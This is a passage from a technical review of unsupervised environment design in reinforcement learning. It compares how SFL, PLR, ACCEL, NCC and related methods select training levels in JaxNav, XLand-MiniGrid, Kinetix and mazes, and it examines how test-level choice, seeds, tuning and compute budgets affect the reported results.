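Rutherford and colleagues tracked the stored levels through three training runs per method. The table shows averages over training.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
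|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels drawn by SFL, before selection | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Levels selected by SFL | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly more learnable than unselected random levels, even when the buffers were restricted to the 50 highest-scoring levels. But the agent's success rate was higher on them, rising from 0.69 on random levels to about 0.85 for PLR and higher still for ACCEL. The selection apparently removed many levels that the agent never solves and kept those it always solves. Removing impossible maps saves training time, which may be why PLR still beat DR with one robot.

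Few random levels are useful by this measure. Since learnability can't exceed 0.25, an average of 0.01 could come from about 4% of levels that the agent solves half the time and 96% that it always or never solves. A filter that can recognize those few useful levels could therefore improve greatly on random sampling.

ACCEL's stored maps had the most walls, because its edits can keep adding them, but these maps didn't require much complicated steering. Maps with high learnability tended to have many corners and tight gaps. They had slightly fewer walls than the maps in PLR's buffer, and their shortest routes were only slightly longer. Much of the difficulty in JaxNav comes from controlling the robot, so the number of walls is a poor measure of how hard a map is.

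### The value function as the likely cause

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value function is the cause. Both MaxMC and PVL depend on its predictions, and a robot that sees only nearby obstacles can't reliably predict whether it will reach the goal.

This is the "shared" prediction problem from the earlier example of mazes A, B and C. If the robot can't tell a map it has mastered from one where it often crashes, it predicts too low a return on the mastered map, so both scores stay high there.

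In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead and colleagues add that the bias comes partly from how the estimates are designed. A useful regret estimate should be low on unsolvable levels, and PVL and MaxMC achieve this by giving higher scores to levels where the agent has earned high returns. In practice, this favours levels that the agent solves often.

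Rutherford and colleagues didn't test their explanation by giving the value function the whole map. Gilewicz and colleagues' benchmark on four-legged robots comes closer to that test. The walking policy is blind, but the value function receives a 5 by 5 grid of terrain heights during training, so it can tell levels apart. The benchmark runs robust PLR with either PVL or learnability as the score. The table gives success rates in percent over five runs, on the moderately easy random terrains and on structured terrains that no method trained on.

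| Robot | Random, DR | Random, PVL | Random, learnability | Structured, DR | Structured, PVL | Structured, learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 55.9 |
| Go1 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 45.1 | 30.2 | 38.3 | 40.5 |
| Go2 | 20.0 | 23.7 | 22.0 | 20.4 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Barkour vB | 20.9 | 33.5 | 31.1 | 22.3 | 37.0 | 45.2 |
| Spot | 14.9 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 15.4 |

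On random terrain, PVL did about as well as learnability on every robot except Spot, and it beat DR by more than 10 points on Go1 and Barkour. This fits the idea that PVL works better when the value function has the information it needs. But on structured terrain, learnability led PVL by more than four times the standard error for both Barkour and Spot, so a better-informed value function doesn't make the two scores equivalent. Testing the idea directly would also require runs with a blind value function, which the benchmark doesn't include.

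### How SFL works

Sampling For Learnability avoids the value function by measuring the success rate directly. In JaxNav it works as follows:

1. SFL draws 5,000 random levels.
2. The current agent plays each level for 2,000 steps without learning. Repeated attempts on the same level give its success rate p.
3. SFL calculates p(1 − p) for every level and stores the 100 levels with the highest values.
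4. For the next 50 updates, the agent trains in 256 parallel copies of the environment, whose levels come at random from those 100.
5. SFL discards the stored levels and starts again with the improved agent.

With four robots, the score is the sum of the individual values:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(1-p_i).$$

If two robots always reach their goals and the other two never do, the team's average success rate is 0.5, but the score is 0. The score adds a separate value for each robot, so such a level is not mistaken for a half-solved one.

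In JaxNav, unlike in mazes, SFL worked best when it trained only on selected levels, in line with the theory behind robust PLR. Smaller buffers also worked better there, possibly because the task is harder and the agent needs more practice on each level.

Each round of scoring takes 10 million simulated steps (5,000 × 2,000). The agent then learns from about 6.6 million steps (50 × 256 × 512) before the next round. SFL therefore uses about two and a half times as many simulated steps as DR for the same number of updates. The extra steps take little time on a GPU, and a one-robot run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with DR and 84 with robust PLR. Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL 6% fewer updates to match ACCEL's computing time.

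The four-robot experiments did not include this adjustment. All methods had the same number of updates, but on the same type of graphics card an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18. SFL's lead over DR is probably too large to come from the extra time alone, since SFL mostly failed on 77 levels and DR mostly failed on 249. But the comparison doesn't show how DR would have done with as much computing time or as many simulated steps as SFL.

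### Selecting by something close to true regret

If the regret estimates are at fault, a more accurate measure of regret should work. Rutherford and colleagues tested this by replacing SFL's score with 1 − p, where p is the policy's success rate on a level, and sampling only levels with a route to the goal. A perfect policy would always succeed on those levels, so 1 − p is the regret in success rate, though it ignores how quickly and safely the robot drives. They call this method an oracle because it requires knowing in advance which levels are solvable.

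Only the oracle matched SFL on both the worst-case levels and a set of hand-designed maps. Of the 10,000 random levels, the oracle solved 9,835 at least 90% of the time, and SFL solved 9,797. The oracle mostly failed on 77 levels, and SFL on 70.

Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score performed poorly. An impossible level has p = 0 and therefore the highest possible score of 1. The buffer holds only the top 2% of the levels drawn, so if more than 2% of random levels are impossible, they can fill the buffer completely, and the agent would then train only on impossible levels.

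The oracle's success supports the theory behind regret-based UED. It trained the same kind of agent in the same way as SFL, and high-regret levels proved good for training. PLR and ACCEL were designed to find such levels, but their regret estimates caused them to select levels the agent had already mastered. The later maze experiments with NCC, where true regret was available, support the same conclusion.

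The comparison with DR is harder to interpret because DR also trained on impossible maps. The average success rate of 0.69 on random levels suggests there were many. A DR agent trained only on solvable levels would show how much of the oracle's advantage comes from that restriction, but Rutherford and colleagues don't report one.

PLR also scores a level from much less experience than SFL or the oracle, so its scores could be worse simply because they are noisier. But SFL did worse when it used PVL as its score, which suggests that the choice of score matters too. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, but they still didn't match SFL, so the score wasn't their only weakness.

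### Which levels have to be excluded

Further one-robot experiments changed how the score depends on the success rate, while keeping it at zero for levels that the agent always or never solves:

- A score that falls steadily as the success rate rises, much like true regret, worked about as well as learnability. It needs no advance knowledge of solvability, because levels that the agent has never solved score zero.
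- A score that rises with the success rate did much worse. MaxMC had roughly this tendency in the test on 2,500 levels.
- Giving all levels between the two extremes the same score was worse than learnability but still better than PLR and ACCEL.
- Moving the peak of the score from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best result, and a peak at 0.99 gave a poor one.

Rutherford and colleagues conclude that learnability does more than exclude mastered and unsolved levels. The results support this, but they also suggest that exclusion alone provides much of the benefit, since scoring the remaining levels equally was enough to beat the older methods. The exact shape of the curve matters less in JaxNav, as long as it doesn't favour nearly mastered levels.

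### Regret that training can't remove

Exact regret works in JaxNav because one policy can succeed on almost every solvable level. Beukman and colleagues tested exact regret in tasks where no single policy can do this. Their main example uses the two look-alike T-mazes described earlier, where no policy can bring the average regret below 1.

Researchers used robust PLR to train an agent on a mixture of T-mazes and ordinary mazes, scoring each maze by its exact regret. Robust PLR eventually replayed almost nothing but T-mazes, and the agent performed poorly on ordinary test mazes. Better regret estimates could not have helped, because the scores were already exact.

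A game with 64 levers shows the same problem in numbers. Pulling the correct lever earns 1 point and any other costs 1. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In the others it can't, and all rewards are ten times as large. A guess among hidden levers earns

$$10\left(\tfrac{1}{64}-\tfrac{63}{64}\right)\approx -9.7$$

on average, while a player who knew the answer would get 10. The regret is therefore about 19.7, and no amount of training reduces it. Regret on a visible level is at most 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden levels, and its agents then failed even when they could see the answer.

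Beukman and colleagues propose a method called ReMiDi to get past this point. It runs robust PLR for a fixed period, then starts a new buffer and rejects levels that the agent couldn't tell apart from those in the old one. The agent then learns only in situations that distinguish the new levels from the old, so its behaviour on the old levels stays about the same. In the lever game, ReMiDi's agents chose correctly whenever the answer was visible. In a simulated walking task mixed with levels that required guessing a hidden action, they scored 257 with a four-legged body, compared with −50 for robust PLR.

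ReMiDi depends on determining whether an episode on one level could also have happened on another. The researchers tested it on tasks where they could calculate this exactly, which is rarely possible elsewhere. The experiments also had no domain randomization (DR) baseline. Under DR, the agent would at least have continued to see ordinary mazes and visible levers, because DR doesn't concentrate on levels with high regret.

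Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to produce irreducible regret, and they note that it had not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. The usual estimates may even have limited the problem by being inaccurate, since a method that can't find the highest-regret levels can't get stuck on them. If so, better estimates would make the problem more likely in tasks where levels look alike but require different actions.

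### Where learnability falls short

SFL could also keep selecting the T-mazes after the agent has nothing left to learn from them. An agent that chooses an arm at random solves each T-maze half the time, which gives both mazes the maximum learnability of 0.25. If it always chose the left arm, it would solve one T-maze every time and the other never, and both would score 0. Neither Rutherford's nor Beukman's team tested SFL on these mazes. Beukman and colleagues give the T-mazes a "learnability" of 0, but they use the word for the amount of regret that training can still remove, which SFL's p(1 − p) doesn't measure.

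Chance events in the environment cause a similar problem. If a random gust of wind determines whether the robot succeeds, its success rate on that level can stay at one half however well it drives. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit SFL to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. The variance-based score that Monette and colleagues later used in Craftax handles graded rewards but has the same problem.

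Measuring success rates takes many more episodes than calculating PVL or MaxMC, and the extra episodes would take a long time in a slow simulator or on real robots. SFL also can't create levels, so it has little useful to select if a random generator almost never produces a level that the agent solves some of the time.

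## XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix from 2024

In XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix, the task itself differs from level to level, whereas mazes, race tracks and JaxNav maps vary only the layout. The agent therefore faces a much wider range of problems. Selecting levels by learnability outperformed DR in both environments. The evidence that the regret estimates MaxMC and PVL improve on DR is much weaker.

### Tasks with hidden rules

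*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is a fast, open-source gridworld modelled on XLand, a 3D environment whose code is not public. Each level is a *ruleset*, which consists of a goal and a list of rules about how objects combine, both hidden from the agent.

In one example, the goal is to place a red circle next to a green one, but the grid contains no red circle. The agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns the two into a red circle. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, the goal becomes unreachable for the rest of that attempt.

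The agent therefore gets repeated attempts, or trials, at the same ruleset. The objects start in new random positions each time, but the rules don't change and the agent's network keeps its memory. A good agent uses the early trials to work out the rules and the later ones to apply them. Training an agent to pick up new tasks this way is a form of meta-learning. The experiments below use a grid of 13 by 13 tiles with four rooms, for which the default limit is 507 steps per trial. Nikulin and colleagues set this limit to stop agents from solving tasks by brute force without using their memory.

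XLand-MiniGrid's generator works backwards from a goal. It picks rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need. The grid starts with only the objects that no rule produces. Every ruleset should therefore have a solution, whereas a random maze may not. Nikulin and colleagues generated the rulesets in advance because the procedure is too complex to run efficiently on a GPU during training. Their largest sets hold 3 million rulesets each.

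PLR and SFL can use a stored set because they only need to draw a ruleset and play it again. ACCEL needs to edit the ruleset, and the edited version will usually not be in the set. A careless edit could also break the chain. If the pyramid and the square produced a blue circle instead of a red one, the goal in the example would be impossible. An editor that keeps the chain intact seems feasible, but Rutherford and colleagues treated ACCEL as inapplicable and left it out.

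### DR, PLR and SFL on 3 million rulesets

Rutherford and colleagues trained five agents per method on the most varied of the stored sets. Their settings imply that DR trained for 10 billion steps, divided into 298 rounds. In each round, the agent trained on 8,192 rulesets for 4,096 steps each, enough for at least eight trials per ruleset.

SFL scores 40,000 rulesets every four rounds. This takes about 203 million steps, more than the 134 million the agent then learns from, and here it noticeably slowed training. Rutherford and colleagues therefore gave SFL less training so that its running time matched PLR's. Both took about 4 hours 51 minutes, and DR took 4 hours 43 minutes.

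SFL beat both DR and PLR on mean return and on the worst cases in the CVaR evaluation. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of final scores, and does not claim that PLR beat DR on either measure.

SFL's lead can't come from filtering out impossible levels, since the rulesets have solutions. The test doesn't seem to put DR at a disadvantage either, because the evaluation rulesets appear to come from the training distribution. Craftax also used the same distribution for training and evaluation, but most filters failed to help there. The difference may be that a Craftax world offers both easy and hard achievements, while a ruleset has a single goal, so the agent learns little from the whole round if that goal is too hard.

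SFL selected rulesets with far fewer rules than average throughout training. PLR's selections started at the average and became easier later. Part of SFL's advantage may therefore come from easier tasks. Nikulin and colleagues also provide stored sets with simpler rulesets, so training on a random mixture of simple and complex sets would have been a useful baseline, but the comparison doesn't include it.

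PLR also considered far fewer candidates than SFL. With a replay rate of 95%, it drew only about 120,000 new rulesets during a run, while SFL scored between two and three million. Each method was tuned with only one run for each of 32 combinations of settings, so luck may have influenced which settings were chosen.

### A different best score from JaxNav

On XLand-MiniGrid, Rutherford and colleagues repeated some of their JaxNav tests of alternative scores. These scores are all zero for levels that the agent always or never solves.

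| Score for the remaining levels | Result in JaxNav | Result in XLand-MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as the success rate rises | about as good as learnability | poor |
| Same for all | worse than learnability, better than PLR | worse than learnability, better than PLR |
| Rises with the success rate | much worse than learnability | closest to learnability |

The score that falls as the success rate rises is close to true regret, and it did well only in JaxNav. In XLand-MiniGrid, favouring rulesets that the agent already solved fairly often worked better. One possible reason is that the agent learns less from a rare success when it also has to discover the rules, because the success may have been an accident.

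This complicates the explanation for PLR's weak results. In JaxNav, MaxMC was higher on levels with higher success rates, which looked like its main fault. In XLand-MiniGrid, that tendency alone does little harm if mastered levels score zero. MaxMC can still score them above zero when the value function underestimates their return.

### How NCC chooses levels

The largest reported improvement on XLand-MiniGrid comes from NCC, the method that Monette and colleagues also tested in mazes and Craftax. PLR derives its replay probabilities from a fixed formula based on ranks. NCC learns a probability for each stored level by gradient steps:

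1. NCC stores 4,000 random levels and gives each the same probability.
2. It draws a batch of levels according to these probabilities, and the agent trains on them.
3. It scores all the stored levels with the current agent.
4. It raises the probabilities of high-scoring levels, then adjusts the whole list to the nearest one that has no negative entries and sums to 1.
5. In the practical version, NCC also scores newly drawn levels and keeps the 4,000 best from the old and new ones combined. On XLand-MiniGrid it draws 8,192 new rulesets per round.

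Let x be the agent's weights, y_i the probability of level i and s_i(x) its score. When the score is regret, the agent and the level chooser play the game

$$\min_x\ \max_y\ \sum_i y_i\,s_i(x) + \alpha H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_i y_i\log y_i.$$

H is the entropy of the distribution, which is largest when all levels are equally likely. The coefficient α determines how much the chooser gains from spreading out the distribution. For a fixed agent, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(s_i/α). With two levels that score 0.25 and 0.05, an α of 0.2 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and an α of 0.05 gives 98% and 2%. At α = 0, the chooser always picks the first level.

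### What the theorem covers

The entropy term also makes the proof possible. It makes the chooser's objective curve downward in every direction, so there is always a single best distribution, which changes smoothly as the agent learns. Without the term, the objective would be linear in y, and a tiny change in the scores could move the best choice from one level to another.

Monette and colleagues use this to prove that NCC finds a policy x* with

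$$\Big\lVert \nabla_x \max_y f(x^*,y)\Big\rVert < \epsilon \quad\text{within}\quad O\!\left(\frac{\Delta\,\ell^3}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}+\frac{\ell^3}{\alpha\,\epsilon^4}\right)\ \text{iterations},$$

where f is the objective above, ℓ limits how quickly its slope can change, and Δ is the gap between the first policy and x*. At x*, no small change to the agent's weights noticeably improves its result against the best-responding chooser. A very different policy could still be much better. The theorem also promises only that training passes through such a policy at some point, not that it ends there.

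The guarantee covers only the stored levels, not every level the generator could produce. The entropy bonus weakens it further. In mazes, where NCC scored 4,000 levels by regret with α = 0.032, the bonus can reach 0.032 × ln 4000, or about 0.27, while regret never exceeds 1.

The proof assumes a fixed buffer, a smooth network and plain gradient steps, with the agent learning much more slowly than the chooser. Every action and level must keep some minimum probability. The score must be regret or the negative of the return, so that whatever the agent gains, the chooser loses.

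The XLand-MiniGrid runs differ from the theorem's setting in most respects. They use PPO with an adaptive optimizer, replace stored levels during training, and score levels by learnability. They also set α to 0, which makes the bound on the number of iterations infinite and means the objective no longer rewards a spread-out distribution. The theorem therefore does not explain NCC's results there.

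### NCC's results on XLand-MiniGrid

Over 10 runs per method, NCC with learnability had a considerably higher solve rate than DR, PLR and SFL, and the results were similar in the CVaR evaluation. NCC did not have this advantage when it used PVL as the scoring function. The sampling procedure was the same in both cases, so learning the sampling probabilities isn't enough without a good scoring function.

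The comparison with DR is better controlled on XLand-MiniGrid than it was in mazes, because NCC, PLR and DR have the same learning rate, discount factor, batch layout and other listed PPO settings. NCC uses a different optimizer, but its PVL version does too, so the optimizer is unlikely to have caused the gain. An NCC run with learnability took about 3.5 hours, 30% longer than a DR run.

However, the shared learning rate was a tenth of the one Rutherford and colleagues had used for all methods, which may have hurt DR's performance. SFL kept the higher rate and still lost to NCC, although an SFL run took more than nine hours. Since SFL had beaten DR at the higher rate in the 2024 comparison, NCC would probably beat DR at that rate too, but nobody has published that experiment.

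### Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) also varies the agent's body. A level is a two-dimensional scene of circles and polygons, some of them connected by joints. The agent controls every motor and thruster in the scene. Its goal is to make a green shape touch a blue one, which earns 1 point. It loses 1 point if the green shape touches a red one. It also gets a small extra reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together.

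These few parts can represent a walking robot, a pinball table or a lunar lander. In one hand-designed level, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. The agent sees the position, speed and properties of every object, and the physics is deterministic.

The random generator gives every level one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. It also rejects levels that are solved when the agent does nothing. Matthews and colleagues therefore use "DR" to mean random sampling with a basic filter. Many of the remaining levels are still impossible to solve, and there is no practical way to identify them in advance.

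The levels come in three sizes. The test set has 74 hand-designed levels that the generator could in principle produce but the agent never trains on. Each method trained for 5 billion steps, and the main SFL results come from five runs per size.

SFL beat DR at all three level sizes, though both did worse as the levels got larger. On the largest levels, agents trained with DR scored below a random policy. Matthews and colleagues suggest that large random levels are more often unsolvable and so provide less useful experience. This would explain why the agents learned nothing, but not why they did worse than chance. They may have learned habits that reduce losses on unsolvable levels, such as avoiding red shapes, but hurt their performance on solvable ones.

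SFL used little extra simulation this time. Its settings imply about 6 million scoring steps for every 67 million training steps, so it ran roughly 9% more simulation steps than DR for the same number of updates.

In a further test on medium-sized levels, Matthews and colleagues replaced their transformer, which processes each object separately, with a network that receives all the numbers in one long list. SFL did significantly worse with this network but still beat DR with the transformer, so the choice of levels mattered more than a substantial improvement in the network. Turning off the generator's filter made no large difference to SFL, probably because SFL already gives a score of zero to levels the agent always solves.

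### PLR and ACCEL in Kinetix

Matthews and colleagues also ran PLR and ACCEL on the medium and large levels, and neither significantly outperformed DR. They describe these runs as preliminary. The PLR settings, including MaxMC as the score, are those Rutherford and colleagues chose for mazes, so better settings for Kinetix may exist.

Monette and colleagues cite *Kinetix* for the claim that DR falls behind other UED methods as environments become more complex. The results support this only for SFL. DR did not fall behind PLR or ACCEL, even on the large levels where its agents did worse than chance. All three methods were probably failing there for a similar reason, since a method gains little from choosing levels if it can't recognize the few useful ones.

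These results also cast some doubt on the idea that MaxMC fails because the agent sees too little of the level. Unlike a JaxNav robot, a Kinetix agent sees the whole scene, yet PLR with MaxMC still brought no significant gain. The outcome may instead be hard to predict because a small difference in a joint's position can decide whether a machine works. Matthews and colleagues did not measure how well MaxMC tracks success in Kinetix, so this explanation is a guess.

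### Learnability as the common factor

Two methods have a reported advantage over DR here: SFL in both task spaces and NCC in XLand-MiniGrid. Both score levels by how often the agent succeeds, and favour those it solves only some of the time. They sample levels in considerably different ways, so the gains most likely come from the scoring.

A direct test of whether learnability explains SFL's advantage would use it as PLR's scoring function and change nothing else. Rutherford and colleagues did this in mazes and JaxNav, where it improved PLR, but PLR still performed worse than SFL. No one has published that experiment for XLand-MiniGrid or Kinetix, so some of SFL's advantage there could come from scoring more candidate levels or from measuring each one over more steps.

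The three studies are also not independent. Michael Beukman and Jakob Foerster co-wrote all three, and the first introduced SFL. Outside this group, in the Craftax experiments with levels written by a language model, SFL did no better than fresh random worlds. But a success rate is most informative when each level has a single goal and many levels are out of the agent's reach, and Craftax meets neither condition.

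## How test levels, seeds, tuning and budgets shape the results

Many of the leads over DR in these comparisons are so small that different test mazes, a few more training runs or another way of counting the budget could reverse them. The published maze results for PACE, which scores a level by how far an update moves the agent's weights, are detailed enough to show how much these choices matter.

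### Choosing the test mazes

Yuan and colleagues tested every agent on the same 12 mazes, and robust PLR had a slightly higher mean solve rate than DR. The table shows both means for different subsets of those mazes.

| Test mazes | DR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms, Labyrinth2, Maze | 0.706 | 0.520 |
| SixteenRooms with fewer doors, SmallCorridor, LargeCorridor | 0.393 | 0.668 |
| All 12 | 0.599 | 0.650 |
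| All except SixteenRooms with fewer doors | 0.612 | 0.621 |

The agents are the same in every row. The first two rows are extreme cases, but reversals are common. DR has the higher mean in 72 of the 220 possible sets of three mazes. Robust PLR's overall lead comes almost entirely from one maze, the version of SixteenRooms with fewer doors. Without that maze, the lead falls from 0.05 to under 0.01.

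DR's lead in the first row is less than twice its standard error, so it could be noise between training runs. Robust PLR's lead in the second row is about three to five times its standard error, depending on how strongly an agent's results on different mazes are correlated. That suggests a real difference in how the agents handle those layouts, even though the row was picked for its large gap.

A hand-designed maze can show whether an agent copes with a structure that its training generator rarely produces, such as a long spiral. But the result is weak evidence about mazes in general, because the maze wasn't sampled from a defined population. Rutherford and colleagues call such levels arbitrary for this reason, and add that these levels don't test UED's central claim that the agent does well even on the worst levels it could solve.

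A result from a single maze is narrow evidence. DR led robust PLR by 0.27 on one version of SixteenRooms and trailed it by 0.52 on the other, even though the two versions share a basic layout.

Results vary less between training runs when agents are tested on a family of structured mazes than on a single fixed maze. On PerfectMaze, which generates a new maze for each episode, the standard deviation across training runs was between 0.03 and 0.12 for the five methods. On the two fixed labyrinths, it was between 0.15 and 0.46. A small difference between two agents can determine whether they solve a particular labyrinth, but it matters less when the score is an average over many layouts.

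### Agents that solve a maze always or never

On Maze2, DR had a mean solve rate of 0.403 with a standard deviation of 0.473 across 10 training runs. Plain PLR had a mean of 0.658 with a standard deviation of 0.364. PLR's lead of 0.255 looks large, but its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.473^2+0.364^2}{10}}\approx 0.19.$$

The range within two standard errors of the estimate is −0.12 to 0.63, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for domain randomization. With five runs per method and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.27 and the range −0.28 to 0.79. Several of the comparisons on walking, race tracks and XLand-MiniGrid used five runs.

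The standard deviations are large because most agents solve this maze either almost always or almost never. If four of the 10 agents always solved it and the other six never did, the standard deviation would be 0.52, only slightly above DR's. Each agent's 100 attempts give a precise estimate of that agent's success rate, but they add little information about the method because there are only 10 agents.

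Each method would need about 22 runs for PLR's lead to reach two standard errors, and about 43 for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the 5% significance level. Averaging over 12 mazes helps, but less than 12 separate experiments would, because the same agents play all 12 mazes.

### Recommended statistics

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* measured how much a paper's conclusions depend on which training runs it happens to include. Agarwal's team trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller groups of runs from the results. Comparisons of the median score, the usual summary on that benchmark, were unreliable with 20 or 30 runs and needed 50 to 100.

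Simpler tasks need fewer runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example using DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on a small task called PuddleWorld. With 10 runs, four of the confidence intervals it compares did not contain the mean estimated from 250 samples. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and about 30 gave an accurate mean.

Since few researchers can afford 50 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend getting more out of a handful:

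- *Stratified bootstrap intervals* show the uncertainty of an overall score. For each task, the procedure draws runs at random from the actual ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. On Atari, these intervals were about right with 10 runs.
- A *performance profile* plots the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. On Maze2, DR's profile would be nearly flat at around 40%, which reveals the split between agents that the mean of 0.403 hides.
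- The *optimality gap*, the average shortfall from a target score, accompanies the IQM.
- The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another. If every agent solved Maze2 always or never, this would be about 0.63 for PLR over DR, counting ties as half.

By the last measure, one later method had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating PLR on the Procgen games, although its designers had reported an improvement. Agarwal's team also asks researchers to publish the score of every run, and prefers intervals and effect sizes to significance tests, which give only a yes or no.

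Two of the recommendations need adapting for UED. The stratified bootstrap draws runs separately for each task, which makes sense on Atari, where researchers train a new agent for every game. In UED, one agent plays all the test mazes, so an agent with poor navigation habits may fail several of them. The resulting correlation between mazes could raise the standard error of DR's mean over the 12 mazes from about 0.03 to as much as 0.09. Drawing whole agents, each with all 12 of its results, would account for this correlation.

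The IQM also discards the lowest quarter of the results, where a method meant to be robust should show its advantage. PACE has a mean of 0.83 on the 12 mazes but an IQM of 0.96, which leaves out most of its failures.

Recent UED papers follow the advice only in part. Yuan and colleagues come closest, using 10 runs and reporting IQMs, optimality gaps and intervals, though the intervals seem to reflect the spread across mazes. Their most useful table may be the one giving each maze's mean and standard deviation, because readers can use it to check the comparisons. Monette and colleagues cite the Atari study but report means with standard errors. Rutherford and colleagues do the same, using 10 runs in mazes and one-robot JaxNav and five elsewhere.

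Standard-error bars are easy to misread. When two equally long bars just touch, the difference between the means is only 1.4 times its own standard error, and a difference at least that large occurs by chance about one time in six. A 95% interval is wider than these bars, especially with few runs, extending about 2.3 standard errors either side of the mean with 10 runs and 2.8 with five.

### Tuning

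Selecting settings by their test results, as Yuan's team did for PACE, can raise a method's score partly by chance. Suppose that all 210 combinations of settings in the PACE search were equally good and that each had one training run. If the mazes are independent, the mean score over 12 mazes has a standard deviation of about 0.06 between PACE runs, so the best of the 210 would score about 0.17 above average. This advantage disappears if the final scores come from new runs.

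The other advantage remains even with new runs, because the search picks settings that suit those 12 mazes. This favours PACE over DR, but PACE also leads on the much larger mazes, which suggests that this advantage only partly explains its lead.

The comparison with PLR and ACCEL may also be affected. The paper's list of settings gives the buffer size, replay probability and temperature only once, under PACE. If PLR and ACCEL used the same values, they ran with settings chosen for a different score.

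Rutherford's team made choices that mostly favour the baselines. In JaxNav, they ran every method with the PPO settings they had tuned for DR. This favours DR because the best learning rate for random levels may not be the best for a small set of difficult ones. A lead over DR is therefore more convincing than it would be if they had tuned the settings for the new method.

The researchers also used 60 tuning runs for their own method, SFL, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. They tuned SFL one setting at a time but tried every combination for the other two. If anything, this favours ACCEL and PLR, although with three runs per combination, a larger search also gives more chances to pick a lucky one. The count leaves out any adjustments made while developing SFL. No paper in this field reports such adjustments for its own method.

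On XLand-MiniGrid, they took the PPO settings from the benchmark's own defaults and tried each combination of PLR or SFL settings only once. How much does a single run cost? Let s be the standard deviation of true quality between settings, e the standard deviation between runs with the same settings, and n the number of runs per setting. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, picking the best-looking setting captures on average

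$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2/n}}$$

of the gain that perfect measurements would give. When s and e are equal, this is 71% with one run and 87% with three. Tuning on one run therefore still helps, but it helps PLR and SFL by uncertain amounts, and DR gets no benefit because it has nothing to tune except the PPO settings. The choice favours PLR and SFL slightly over DR, and neither of the two over the other.

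### Steps, updates and hours

Robust PLR learns only from replayed levels, so an equal number of updates means more simulation than DR uses. If it replays a level with probability p, it simulates 1/p steps for every step it learns from. Robust ACCEL also tries out an edited level after each replay, which brings the total to

$$\frac{1}{p}+1.$$

With p = 0.5, these formulas give 2 and 3, the figures Rutherford and colleagues report. The ACCEL formula also fits the 2022 walking experiment, where ACCEL replayed levels 90% of the time. It gives 2.1, and ACCEL used 2.07 billion steps against roughly 1 billion for DR.

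Extra steps don't translate directly into extra time. The table combines the step counts implied by Rutherford's settings with the measured running times.

| Method | Steps per step learned from, mazes | Minutes, mazes | Steps per step learned from, JaxNav | Minutes, JaxNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 1 | 28 | 1 | 42 |
| Robust PLR | 2 | 39 | 2 | 84 |
| Robust ACCEL | 3 | 34 | 3 | 98 |
| SFL | 8.6 | 29 | 2.5 | 46 |

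In mazes, SFL uses far more simulated steps than the other methods but is nearly the fastest, because it scores levels in parallel. On a simulator that can run only a few levels at once, it could take several times as long as DR.

The fair unit for matching training budgets depends on the experiment's purpose. If experience is hard to collect, as on a real robot or in a slow simulator, methods should get equal numbers of environment steps, including steps used only to score levels. If the question is whether agents learn more from selected levels than from random ones, equal updates are better because every agent then gets the same amount of training. If the limit is time on one machine, methods should get equal running time.

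Of the three, hours are the hardest to compare across settings. In the maze experiments of Monette and colleagues, an NCC run took 63 minutes and a DR run 43, but NCC ran on a newer graphics card, so the difference understates how much longer NCC takes on the same hardware. A method's running time in one environment is also a poor guide to its running time in another. In the same study, SFL finished faster than DR in mazes, at 28 minutes, but took over nine hours on XLand-MiniGrid, more than three times as long as DR.

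The budget can also be ambiguous within a single paper. Yuan's team lists 30,000 updates and 245 million steps for every method in mazes, including robust PLR and ACCEL. The two figures can't both be right for methods that discard experience. With PACE's replay probability of 0.7, robust PLR would need about 350 million steps for 30,000 updates, and ACCEL about 600 million. If all methods stopped at 245 million steps, robust PLR made about 21,000 updates and ACCEL about 12,000.

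Under the second reading, the weak results of those two methods would look better, because they matched or slightly beat DR with far less learning. Under the first reading, DR had less simulation than they did. PACE also skips updates on new levels in mazes, so its lead over robust PLR holds under both readings.

The simplest remedy is to give DR the larger budget as well and report both results. Cho and colleagues did this in bipedal walking and found no improvement from doubling DR's updates. Plotting scores against both steps and updates would allow the same comparison without extra runs, as long as training continues far enough.

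### Testing the worst levels from a large sample

Instead of using hand-picked levels, CVaR evaluation runs each agent on 10,000 random, solvable levels and measures its mean success rate on the α% where it does worst. Rutherford's team, which introduced the method to UED, repeats the test for every training run and reports the mean and standard error across runs for a range of α values, from α = 100, which gives the ordinary mean success rate over all the levels, down to α = 1, which covers only the worst 100.

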